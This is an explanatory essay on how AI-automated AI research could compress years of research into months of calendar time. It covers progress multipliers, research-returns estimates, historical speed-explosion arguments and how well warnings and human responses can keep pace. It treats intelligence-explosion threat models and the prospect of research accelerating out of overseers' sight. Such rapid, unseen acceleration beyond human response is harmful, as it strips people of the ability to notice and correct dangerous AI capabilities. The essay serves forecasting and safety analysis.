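# Calendar time and effective research time when AI automates AI research

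## Calendar time and effective research time

People usually measure how fast artificial intelligence (AI) improves by comparing this year's systems with last year's. They can also compare the improvement with the amount of research that went into it. While people do all the research, the two measures stay roughly in step, because a laboratory's staff changes slowly and one year of its work is much like the next. The measures diverge once AI systems do a large share of the research. A laboratory might then do a year's worth of work in a month, while courts, parliaments and construction projects would still take as long as before.

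The extreme form of this prospect is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and progress accelerates without more computing hardware. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, described the underlying idea in 1965, when he argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still better machine. The practical beginnings are recent and lie in the everyday work of AI companies.

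### The research cycle

AI research runs in a loop. Someone has an idea, such as a change to how a model learns, and someone writes the code for it. The team tries the change in a small experiment. If it helps, the company includes it in a large training run, the long computation that produces a new model. The team then tests the new model and gets further ideas from the results.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to their scenario *AI 2027*, describes a typical month at a leading company. One big training run uses most of the computing power, and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with miniature runs in between to catch bugs. Ideas that work at one size move on to the next.

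Some of these smaller loops close within hours. The big loop is slow because a large training run can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term *generation time* for the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, from an AI system to the better one it helps to build.

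Companies handed coding over to AI first. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop that a Georgetown University research centre held in July 2025. They divide AI research into a scientist's part (thinking up hypotheses, designing experiments, making sense of odd results, allocating computing power) and an engineer's part (writing code, watching experiments, fixing bugs, collecting data). At the time of the workshop, AI systems seemed most useful for the engineering, especially coding.

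AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, Chan and colleagues report, and some research staff delegate all of their coding. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. In some situations AI systems predict better than experts which research ideas will work, but GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. The shares of code and work that AI completes also don't show how much it speeds up research as a whole, which is much harder to measure.

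### Effort, time and the multiplier

Calendar time is ordinary elapsed time, in which legislatures pass laws, countries hold elections, companies build factories and people make decisions. Research effort is the combined research work of humans and AI systems, adjusted for quality, so an hour of work by a very good researcher counts for more than an hour by a mediocre one. Cumulative research effort is the running total of this work.

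Effective research time is how long human researchers would have needed to make the same progress without AI help. The progress multiplier is the effective research time a laboratory gains per unit of calendar time. Kokotajlo and Lifland's test is to ask how many weeks of work without AI would match one week with it. If the answer is five weeks, the multiplier is 5.

The test's no-AI side excludes only AI systems from after 2024, and it permits AI in what Kokotajlo and Lifland call a "static role", such as producing training data or serving as the subject of an experiment. Without that exception, the no-AI side could hardly do AI research. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI Futures Project's successor to the *AI 2027* forecasts, calls the same quantity "AI software R&D uplift".

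Task uplift is how much faster a person or a team finishes particular tasks with AI. It is usually larger than the progress multiplier, sometimes much larger. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI system that speeds up all of a company's coding about a hundredfold, and they guess that the progress multiplier would be only 5, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, read the results and argue about what to try next. They stress that both numbers are guesses, but the reason for the gap is sound, so a report that AI has made programmers ten times faster does not mean that research is moving ten times faster.

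### Ten times the researchers

Cumulative research effort is different from effective research time. Suppose one laboratory has 100 researchers and another has 1,000 of the same ability, and both start from the same knowledge. In one year the large laboratory puts in 1,000 researcher-years, as much as the small one does in ten years, but it makes less progress than the small one does in those ten years.

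Some of its people will have done the same work twice, and all of them will have spent more time keeping up with each other. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) draws on two classic results about such losses. Under Brooks's law, from software engineering, the burden of communication grows with the square of the team's size. A team of 100 people has 4,950 pairs, and a team of 1,000 has 499,500. Under Amdahl's law, from computer science, the work that must happen in sequence limits how much faster a job can get. If that work is a tenth of the job, adding people can't make the whole job more than ten times faster.

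Economists fold these losses into a single exponent. The standard equation, which Ord takes from the growth economist Charles Jones, is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their individual productivity. The exponent λ represents the "stepping-on-toes effect". When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice the progress. The term β represents the "fishing-out effect", in which later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones.

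*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts λ at 3/4 for technology in general. Ten to the power of 3/4 is about 5.6, so in one year the large laboratory does as much research as the small laboratory would do in about 5.6 years, using ten years' worth of the small laboratory's research effort. Its effective research time is therefore about 5.6 years.

Fishing-out, the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find, does not affect this comparison. Both laboratories work through the same ideas in the same order of difficulty, and the large one reaches each level 5.6 times sooner. The rising difficulty matters a great deal for whether fast progress can last, but it also slows the human baseline, so it cancels out of the ratio between the two paces.

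The size of the loss from parallel work in AI research is far from settled. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that thirty times as many parallel workers would speed up research only threefold, with a range from 1.5 to 6. That corresponds to a λ of about one third, at which ten times the staff would roughly double the pace. The workers they consider already run at thirty times human speed and compete for scarce computing power, so a low figure makes sense, although it comes from brainstorming rather than data.

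At the high end, the supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper gives a λ of 1.40, an average of historical estimates for three subfields of AI. Taken literally, this means that ten times as many researchers would make twenty-five times as much progress, which is hard to believe of any real laboratory. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so estimates of this kind may count gains that hardware made possible as gains from software research. They also list duplicated effort among the frictions that would hold back an intelligence explosion. For these reasons, a λ below 1 is the safer assumption.

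### The choice of baseline

Every figure for effective research time is a comparison with a hypothetical world, and it means little unless that world is specified. Suppose a field doubles its staff every year and loses nothing to parallel work. Over three years it does one, two and then four units of research, for a total of seven. If its staff stayed at the starting level, the same work would take seven years. If AI systems now do those seven units in one year, they have done three years of research relative to the growing-staff baseline, or seven years relative to the fixed-staff baseline.

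Published forecasts differ in this way. When Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long humans alone would need to get from one AI milestone to the next, they hold the number of researchers and the stock of hardware fixed. Their appendix, however, defines the progress multiplier relative to a company whose staff and computing power have followed past trends. They chose this baseline because, if they used a company's actual workforce, the multiplier would jump whenever the company dismissed researchers, even if its AI had not improved. Dividing their human-only years by their multiplier therefore mixes two baselines. The error should be small over the year or so of calendar time that their central forecast covers, but it would matter over a decade.

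METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used a baseline that includes hardware growth. It asked forecasters about effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. They had to predict whether the relative increase in some two-year period before 2029 would be at least as large as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. METR calls this a "3X" acceleration because a year's progress at the old pace would take four months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses six years of progress in two years as its measure.

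Chan and colleagues measure progress relative to "today's pace". At ten times that pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. But the pace of 2026 already includes a lot of work by AI, so the speedup over what people could manage unaided would be ten times however much AI has already sped up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses another measure, years of technological progress on a growth path without AI, and it covers all technology, not just AI.

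The figures in a forecast depend heavily on how it treats growth in computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that about half of recent AI progress comes from more computing power for training and the other half from software. If AI made software research ten times faster while computing power kept growing as before, overall progress would be about five and a half times as fast as before. One writer could report this forecast as ten years of software progress in a year, and another could report the same forecast as five and a half years of AI progress in a year. The AI Futures Project's newer model lets computing power grow, whereas the 2025 forecast held it constant, so their takeoff times are not directly comparable either.

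### Three claims about smoothness

People who are not worried about sudden change often say that AI progress is smooth. They may mean that it has no jumps, so each model is only somewhat better than the one before. They may mean that it is steady over calendar time, so each year brings roughly as much progress as the last. Or they may mean that it is slow enough for people to respond to. It is easy to mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence of another.

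A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, distinguishes continuity from speed. It treats progress as continuous if one could have predicted the next step from the trend, and adds that continuous progress need not be linear. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with Mount Everest, where every spot on the face is about as high as the spots a millimetre away, but the face is still steep. The post discusses a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI systems progress, without any jump, from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper argue that a laboratory that could replace its human employees with AI could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold and might have vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

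Progress can be very uneven over calendar time even without jumps. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of world economic output, which over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, a curve that is almost flat for most of its length and then climbs more and more steeply. AI progress might follow a similar curve even if each unit of research yielded about as much as before, because the research would be done faster. Google DeepMind assumes in its safety planning that there will be no large jumps, but it measures smoothness against inputs such as computing power and research effort, so its assumption still allows for rapid progress in calendar time.

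Steady progress can also be too fast for people to respond to. If models improve by one equal step a month and a law takes three years to pass, they will have improved by thirty-six steps by the time it passes. Whether people can respond in time depends as much on how fast they act as on how fast the technology improves, so it can't be judged from a graph of AI capabilities alone.

### When a warning is usable

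Suppose a test shows that a model is close to a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The warning interval is the gap between this sign and the danger itself, measured in either calendar time or effective research time. The response lag is the calendar time people need to notice the sign, accept it, decide what to do and put a remedy in place. A warning is usable if its interval in calendar time is longer than the response lag.

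If a warning sign comes one year of effective research time before the danger, and people need six months to respond, they have six months to spare when humans do the research. At a progress multiplier of 5, that year of research takes only about ten weeks of calendar time, so the sign comes too late.

Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe also worried that faster progress would make it harder for researchers, executives, policymakers and the public to notice what AI systems can do, understand it and intervene. They thought it possible that research would speed up enormously in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside it. Some of the time outsiders had to respond would then pass before they saw any sign of the speedup.

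Past AI progress may well have been smooth, and it may stay smooth relative to the amount of research done. But it is unclear whether people would still have enough calendar time to notice a warning and act on it once AI does most of that research.

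## How steady progress per unit of research becomes abrupt on the calendar

If the progress multiplier is constant, calendar time is effective research time divided by the multiplier. At a multiplier of 5, ten years of research take two calendar years. But the multiplier may keep changing, because a better AI system is also likely to be a better researcher. Calendar time is then the sum of each stretch of research divided by the multiplier during that stretch.

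### The conversion

Let E stand for effective research time, t for calendar time and m for the progress multiplier. By the definition of the multiplier,

dE/dt = m

A small piece of research, dE, therefore takes dE/m of calendar time. To get from one level of capability to a higher one, a laboratory has to do all the research in between, from E₁ to E₂. The calendar time T is the sum of all the pieces:

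T = ∫ dE/m, with the integral running from E₁ to E₂

Capability can be any smooth function of E, written C = f(E), so that a little more research always brings a little more capability and never a jump. Its rate of increase on the calendar is

dC/dt = f′(E) · m

Here f′(E) is the progress per unit of research, and m is the pace of research. If f′(E) stays constant while m rises from 1 to 8, a graph of capability against research is a straight line, but a graph of capability against calendar time becomes eight times as steep.

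Calendar time is effective research time divided by the multiplier m, so the slow stretches take up most of the calendar. This means we can't infer much about how long a period took from a high multiplier at its end. For example, a laboratory that does one effective year of research at a multiplier of 1 and another at a multiplier of 9 needs 1 + 1/9 years, or a little over 13 months. Its multiplier over the whole period is 1.8, although the simple average of 1 and 9 is 5.

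### Ten years of research in under three

Take a multiplier that starts at 1 and doubles with every two years of effective research. This rule is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple, and nobody has shown that AI research follows it. In symbols, m = 2^(E/2), and the calendar time for the first E years of research is

T = (2/ln 2) · (1 − 2^(−E/2)) ≈ 2.89 · (1 − 2^(−E/2)) years

The table gives the result for five blocks of two effective years each, both with no ceiling on the multiplier and with a ceiling of 8.

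| Effective years | Multiplier without a ceiling | Calendar months without a ceiling | Calendar months with a ceiling of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 4 to 6 | 4 to 8 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 6 to 8 | 8 to 16 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 8 to 10 | 16 to 32 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| All ten years | | about 34 | about 36 |

Without a ceiling, each block takes half as long as the one before, and ten effective years take about 2.8 calendar years. The first two effective years take more than half of that time. The laboratory completes 1.2 effective years in its first calendar year, 2.2 in its second, and the remaining 6.6 in the next nine and a half months.

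The formula also implies that T never exceeds 2.89 years, however large E becomes. A thousand years of research would fit into the same 2.89 years as ten, which no real laboratory could achieve, so the doubling must stop at some point.

If the multiplier stops rising at 8, the limit disappears and there is no explosion. Every further effective year takes about six and a half weeks, so another hundred would take twelve and a half years. Most of the compression remains, because the first ten effective years take 3.0 calendar years instead of 2.8, with the last four taking 6 months instead of 3.2. A much lower ceiling would matter more. If the multiplier stopped at 2, the first ten effective years would take about 5.4 calendar years.

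The explosion also depends on how the multiplier grows. If it rose by 1 with every two effective years instead of doubling, it would reach 6 after ten effective years of research, which would take about 3.6 calendar years. A hundred effective years would take about 7.9 calendar years, and the calendar time would keep growing without limit as research continued. The two rules give fairly similar calendar times for the first ten effective years, although only doubling produces infinite research in a finite time. That difference is therefore mostly irrelevant to estimating how long the next ten years of research will take.

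### The series argument

The halving blocks form a geometric series, and people have long argued from such series that computer progress could accelerate without limit within a few years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made the argument on a mailing list in November 1996, and the economist Robin Hanson quoted it in his reply, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Hanson, 1996). Yudkowsky started from the observation that computer power doubles every two years, then restated this as a doubling every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. Once computers do the research, each doubling of their speed halves the calendar time that two subjective years take. Computer power would then become infinite four years after the machines matched human researchers.

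The four years are the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on. The smooth version above gives 2.9 years because its researchers speed up continuously, whereas Yudkowsky's researchers work at a constant speed for two subjective years before each sudden doubling.

This argument depends on measuring the doubling time in subjective years. If the multiplier doubled every two calendar years instead, ten effective years would take about 4.3 calendar years and progress would never become infinite. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the subjective version, and that computer power was not the same as smartness.

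Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, brought the argument into academic philosophy. He called it the "speed explosion" and separated it from the intelligence explosion that Good had described, since either could happen without the other. He also considered a case that combines them, in which each machine takes two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If this continued indefinitely, there would be infinitely many generations within four calendar years. Chalmers thought the laws of physics would prevent that, so he argued only that speed and intelligence might go far beyond the human level in a fairly short time before reaching physical limits.

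Chalmers also doubted that hardware trends could date the start of the process, because he thought software was the larger bottleneck. Yudkowsky's 1996 article had predicted a singularity by 2021, but Chalmers noted that Yudkowsky had since marked the article as obsolete and no longer endorsed the estimate. The failed prediction counts against the estimated start of the series, but the series begins only once machines can do the research, so its shape needs a separate test.

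Chalmers credited the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. The original is rather different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, did not add up a series of shrinking intervals, and no machine in his equations thinks faster than before. He modelled a community of computer scientists, partly human and partly artificial, that grows because someone keeps buying more machines:

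dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

Here c is the size of the community, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending. Both c and x start at 1. Solomonoff set A so that a community of constant size would double x every four years, which was roughly the pace at the time. A larger community makes computing cheaper more quickly, which in turn makes the community grow more quickly. For any positive rate of spending, c reaches infinity in a finite time.

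His example starts when ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, cost 100 million dollars. He guessed that they would have cost 100 billion dollars in 1985, and he expected the price to fall to 100 million about forty years later. If a further ten million dollars were then spent each year, the "infinity point" would arrive in about 11 years. With ten times that spending it would arrive in about four and a half years, and with a tenth of it, in about 21 and a half.

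Solomonoff's c works like the progress multiplier, because a community of size 2 does two years of research in one calendar year. He derived its growth from what money could buy, whereas Yudkowsky derived his from chip speed. In Solomonoff's example, c grows roughly as the square root of x, so it doubles about every eight years of effective research. Replacing two years with eight in the formula for T makes the limit four times as long, or about 11.5 years, which is close to the 11 he calculated.

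Solomonoff assumed that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. This ignores duplicated work, but accounting for it changes the result only a little. If the exponent λ for losses from parallel work were 3/4, the multiplier in his model would double about every nine effective years instead of every eight. He suspected that his assumption instead understated progress. In an afterthought to the article, he argued that the parts of one large machine would communicate far better than separate people do, so *n* times the computing capacity would yield much more than *n* times the science.

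He had limited faith in the equations. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and the weak point in his own was the assumption that the cost of computing would fall forever. Up to then, the fall had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see several more coming, but beyond those he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He thought growth by a factor of at least 100 over the 11 years was very likely.

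Hanson's later objection applies most directly to Solomonoff's version. In a discussion on the same mailing list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hanson pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930 but the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened proportionately. He also did not think that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would halve the doubling time. He had no figures for the number of researchers and asked whether anyone else did. If he was right about the trend, later doublings took more work than earlier ones, and a fixed group of researchers would need more subjective years for each successive doubling, however fast they thought. The calendar time for each doubling would then shrink more slowly than Yudkowsky supposed, or not at all.

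Yudkowsky made large concessions in his reply the same day, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), where he described the series as an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible scenario. He wrote that nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever, or that AI systems would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers and need the same time for each doubling. He still thought the series understated what would happen, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence. The series is therefore a lower bound only for readers who share those expectations.

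### Stalls and steps that nobody can shorten

Ten years later Yudkowsky returned to the series with a general equation. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, imagined that the engineers who design computer chips were themselves software running on those chips. Again, he said that this was not realistic. He wrote R(y) for the chip speed that engineers reach after y years of subjective work, and obtained

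dy/dt = R(y)

This equation is the conversion from the beginning of this section with chip speed as the multiplier. Unlike the series, it gives the calendar time for any shape of R, whether R rises exponentially, levels off for a while or stops rising altogether. As long as the engineers are human, their subjective years pass at the same rate as calendar years, so a curve in either kind of time fits the historical record equally well.

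Yudkowsky supposed that chips failed to improve for ten subjective years and then started improving again. The engineers' speed would be constant during the stall, so it would last ten calendar years divided by their speed multiplier. With a multiplier of 8, the stall would last 15 months. Early on, while the multiplier is still close to 1, it would last nearly ten years. Research problems that seem likely to hold up human scientists for a decade may therefore delay AI-driven research much less, provided that the delay consists of work that AI systems can do faster.

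Some delays do not shrink when researchers speed up. Yudkowsky noted that if engineers can think quickly but their instruments and mechanical hands still run at the old speed, the equation has to use the speed of the instruments. A large training run might be another such delay. If every two-year block of effective research includes a three-month run that nobody can shorten, and everything else speeds up as in the doubling example, the five blocks take about 18, 11, 7, 5 and 4 months. Ten effective years then take about 44 calendar months instead of 34. No block can take less than three months, so the multiplier for the research as a whole can never exceed 24/3, or 8. Fixed delays are one way a ceiling could arise.

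The gains might also shrink. Chalmers thought this the most promising objection to the intelligence explosion. A 10% increase in a machine's intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the progress multiplier started at 1 and grew in this way, it would never exceed about 1.21, even after infinitely many improvements, and ten effective years would still take more than eight calendar years. A feedback loop alone is therefore not enough to compress calendar time much, because the compression also depends heavily on the size of the gain at each step.

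Human population growth is a real example of doubling times that shortened for a long time and then stopped shortening. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), which its publisher describes as a rough research note, lists the doublings from about 200 million people in year 0 to 6.4 billion in 2000. They took 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Population growth has since slowed, and by 2026 the next doubling was still far off. Forethought argues that in any real system, accelerating growth is only one part of an S-shaped curve that later flattens. Yet the world changed enormously while population growth was accelerating. For AI research, it is more useful to know how much happens before the curve flattens than whether it eventually does.

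### Abrupt without a jump

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives an example from nuclear physics of smooth growth that could have become too fast for the people watching it to respond. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, so the neutron level doubled about every 1,150 generations, which took two minutes. The team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

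They had that long because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons that come out immediately had alone given the same figure of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth per generation would have been identical and just as smooth, but the fourteen doublings that took 28 minutes in Chicago would have taken 1.4 seconds, too fast for anyone to push a control rod back in.

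The pile shows that whether a change is abrupt depends on how fast it happens compared with how fast people can react. A change is abrupt for someone if much of it happens in the time that person needs to react, even if the curve has no jump. The pile is not evidence about how AI research will behave, and Yudkowsky says he does not mean it as an argument by analogy.

The same holds for the doubling example, even if capability rises by the same amount in every effective year. Suppose again that people need six months to respond. At the start, a little over six months' worth of research happens in that time. Once the multiplier has reached its ceiling of 8, four years' worth does. Without the ceiling, the formula would reach infinity only 4.3 months after the multiplier reached 8, so a response begun at that point would come too late for any level of capability.

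Regular reporting would not necessarily help either. If a laboratory with the ceiling of 8 published one report a year, successive reports would show gains of 1.2, 2.2, 6.4 and then 8 effective years of research. The pace would rise by less than a factor of two between the first and second reports, then nearly triple by the third. Annual reports are too infrequent to show the smooth rise in between.

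People in the early debates already worried about this difference in speed. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) compared it to the difference between evolution and thought. He wrote that animals can often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by working through them in their heads. He thought that faster machines would open up a similar gap and that the change might come "in the blink of an eye".

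In the 1998 discussion, Hal Finney, another member of the mailing list, expected new ideas to leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long limited economic growth. This limit is a good reason to expect AI's effects on the wider economy to lag behind the research, but it is much less reassuring about a dangerous ability that a system can use without wider adoption.

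Solomonoff tried to convey what a hundredfold larger scientific community would be like by asking his readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, large rockets, nuclear power, fusion bombs and large digital computers, all products of the previous hundred years, arriving in a single year. He observed that new technologies had usually come slowly enough for people to develop some understanding of them and adjust. But he thought people had not done very well at deciding how best to use nuclear energy, even with many years to do so.

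## What makes AI-driven research faster, and what still takes calendar time

The examples so far assumed a rule for how the multiplier grows. A standard equation from the economics of innovation gives a reason for it to rise and a test of whether the rise is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating. The equation leaves out much of what could hold research back, such as slow experiments and work that only people can do.

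### From the Jones law to the multiplier

The equation is the one Ord takes from Charles Jones. Dividing it by the level of technology gives a growth rate, which is the form that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho use in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024):

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is now the efficiency of AI software, so if A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. I is research input, whether from people or AI systems, and θ is a constant. As before, β represents how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ represents the losses from working in parallel.

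Suppose first that a fixed staff of people does all the research, and let I = 1 stand for that staff. The time they need is effective research time, E, on a fixed-staff baseline. The equation becomes

dA/dE = θ · A^(1−β)

and its solution is

A^β = βθE

as long as E runs from the start of the field, when A was close to zero. Efficiency is therefore proportional to E^(1/β).

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of automated researchers the chips can run, so I is proportional to A. The pace of research relative to the fixed staff is I^λ, so the multiplier m is proportional to A^λ. Replacing A with E^(1/β) gives

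m ∝ E^(λ/β) = E^r

The exponent r = λ/β is the returns to research. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less calendar time than the one before, and efficiency in the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. If r is exactly 1, efficiency doubles at regular intervals. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

The multiplier rises in every case, even when software progress slows. With an r of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in E makes the multiplier ten times as high, but the software's growth rate falls to a tenth of what it was. This is because the remaining ideas are so much harder to find that the fixed human staff would progress at a hundredth of their earlier rate.

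Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with an automated researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. At the threshold, each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the one before.

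The derivation is simplest if better software only lets AI systems run on less compute. For the case where it instead makes each system more capable, Chan and colleagues reach the same condition by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency. They call this assumption potentially questionable. It may underestimate the increase, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one exceptional researcher.

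### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over by comparing past gains in software efficiency with the research that went into them. Erdil and colleagues did this for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, using data from 2013 to 2024. They measured efficiency by how much less computing power a newer version needed to play as well as an older one, and research input by the number of tests run each day on the project's testing platform. They found an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be 1 or slightly more. Because they counted tests, their estimate is less informative about human work than one based on the number of programmers.

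For AI itself, Chan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Anson Ho, a co-author of the chess study, and Parker Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, but only the 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The interval for computer vision is 0.73 to 2.09, and the interval for the third subfield, the widest, is 0.38 to 2.71.

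These estimates have serious problems. Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting people who had published in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields or includes irrelevant work, depending on how the field is defined. The growth in computing power that may have inflated their λ could also make r too high for a world with fixed hardware. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools and fine-tuning, so they may understate software progress.

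Estimates of r also depend on the method. The easiest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For Stockfish, this gives 55% divided by 23%, or about 2.4, almost three times the result of the more careful analysis. Forethought used the same kind of division to get its figure of about 4 for computer algorithms in general, and it advises being especially skeptical of that figure.

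Forethought's best guess from historical evidence was an r of roughly 1 to 4, which it lowered to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. More recent work also puts r close to the threshold. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues count computing power for experiments as an input alongside staff. Both inputs and the efficiency of algorithms had roughly tripled each year, which gives an r of about 1. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) looks mainly at how efficiently finished models run, since this determines how many automated researchers a company can have. It estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

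The evidence is therefore too weak to show whether r is above or below 1. It also can't show how long r would stay above 1, because software on a fixed stock of chips must eventually approach some physical limit. But progress could still be fast with r below 1. In one Forethought scenario, software efficiency doubles in the first month after full automation and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

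### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate what the estimates by Ho and Whitfill would imply if no other bottleneck appeared. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^0.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the efficiency of training. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, and software is by then improving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

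Research reaches the tenfold pace only at the end of those 17 months. At the starting pace, nine doublings would take about 40 months, so the period contains a little under three and a half years of progress by that measure. But keeping up the starting pace without AI would require ever more people. With a fixed staff, each doubling would take about twice as long as the last, and nine would take about 200 years, so the same 17 months contain about 200 years of research by that measure. At the end of the period, the multiplier is about ten relative to today's pace and several thousand relative to a fixed staff.

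The timing depends on λ as well as r, and a λ of 1.40 is doubtful for the reasons given earlier. With the same r but a λ of 3/4, the tenfold pace would take about 30 months to arrive instead of 17. But the calculation starts from the present pace and leaves out any immediate jump when a company replaces thousands of people with millions of automated researchers. Such a jump would make the tenfold pace arrive sooner.

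### Work that AI cannot do

The calculation assumes full automation. Until then, the work left to people can hold back everything else, and Amdahl's law gives the size of the effect. If AI makes a fraction p of the research cycle s times faster, the cycle as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes up half of the research cycle and becomes 100 times faster. The cycle then takes 50.5% as long as before, so research speeds up only about twofold. Even if coding took no time, research would be only twice as fast.

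Amdahl's law assumes that researchers go on doing the same mix of work. In practice they would probably make more use of whatever had become cheap, for example by writing elaborate software to check an idea before spending scarce computing power on it. Tadepalli allows for this with a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. If AI does a share α of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research input can rise by a factor of at most

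(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

When σ is 0, extra work on other tasks can't make up for a neglected one. Automating half of the tasks then at most doubles research input, as under Amdahl's law, and automating 90% raises it at most tenfold. Tadepalli uses a range for σ from 0 to 0.83, with a central value of 0.61. At 0.61, the limits rise to about sixfold and 370-fold. That value comes from a model of AI's effect on the whole economy, though, and nobody has measured σ well for AI research.

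In his model, a software intelligence explosion requires AI to take over the remaining tasks fast enough and the compute needed to run it to fall fast enough. People become the bottleneck if automation is too slow, and if efficiency improves too slowly, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks with no increase in the total amount of AI work. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations.

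He estimates how fast AI takes over tasks indirectly, using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still do. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If that rate holds and computing power keeps growing, AI would take over more than 90% of the remaining work in a year. The calculation assumes that the 96 tasks are representative of AI research and that only length makes a task hard. Both assumptions probably make the estimated takeover too fast.

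Cunningham and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the software itself. Suppose a model needs two algorithms, each using half of its computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Those improvements can reduce the total computation by at most half. AI probably helps most where checking results takes few resources, such as making existing models run faster, and less where it takes many, as with new model architectures. Some improvements also run out quickly, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. AI research might therefore speed up for a while and then stall. By their rough calculation, the feedback from better AI to faster AI research was still too weak in 2026 for progress to accelerate without more people or chips.

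### Computing power for experiments

Even if AI systems could do every task, they would still need chips to test their ideas. Experiments already take up most of the chips that AI companies use for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went to the final training runs of its models, and the rest to experiments. Millions of automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

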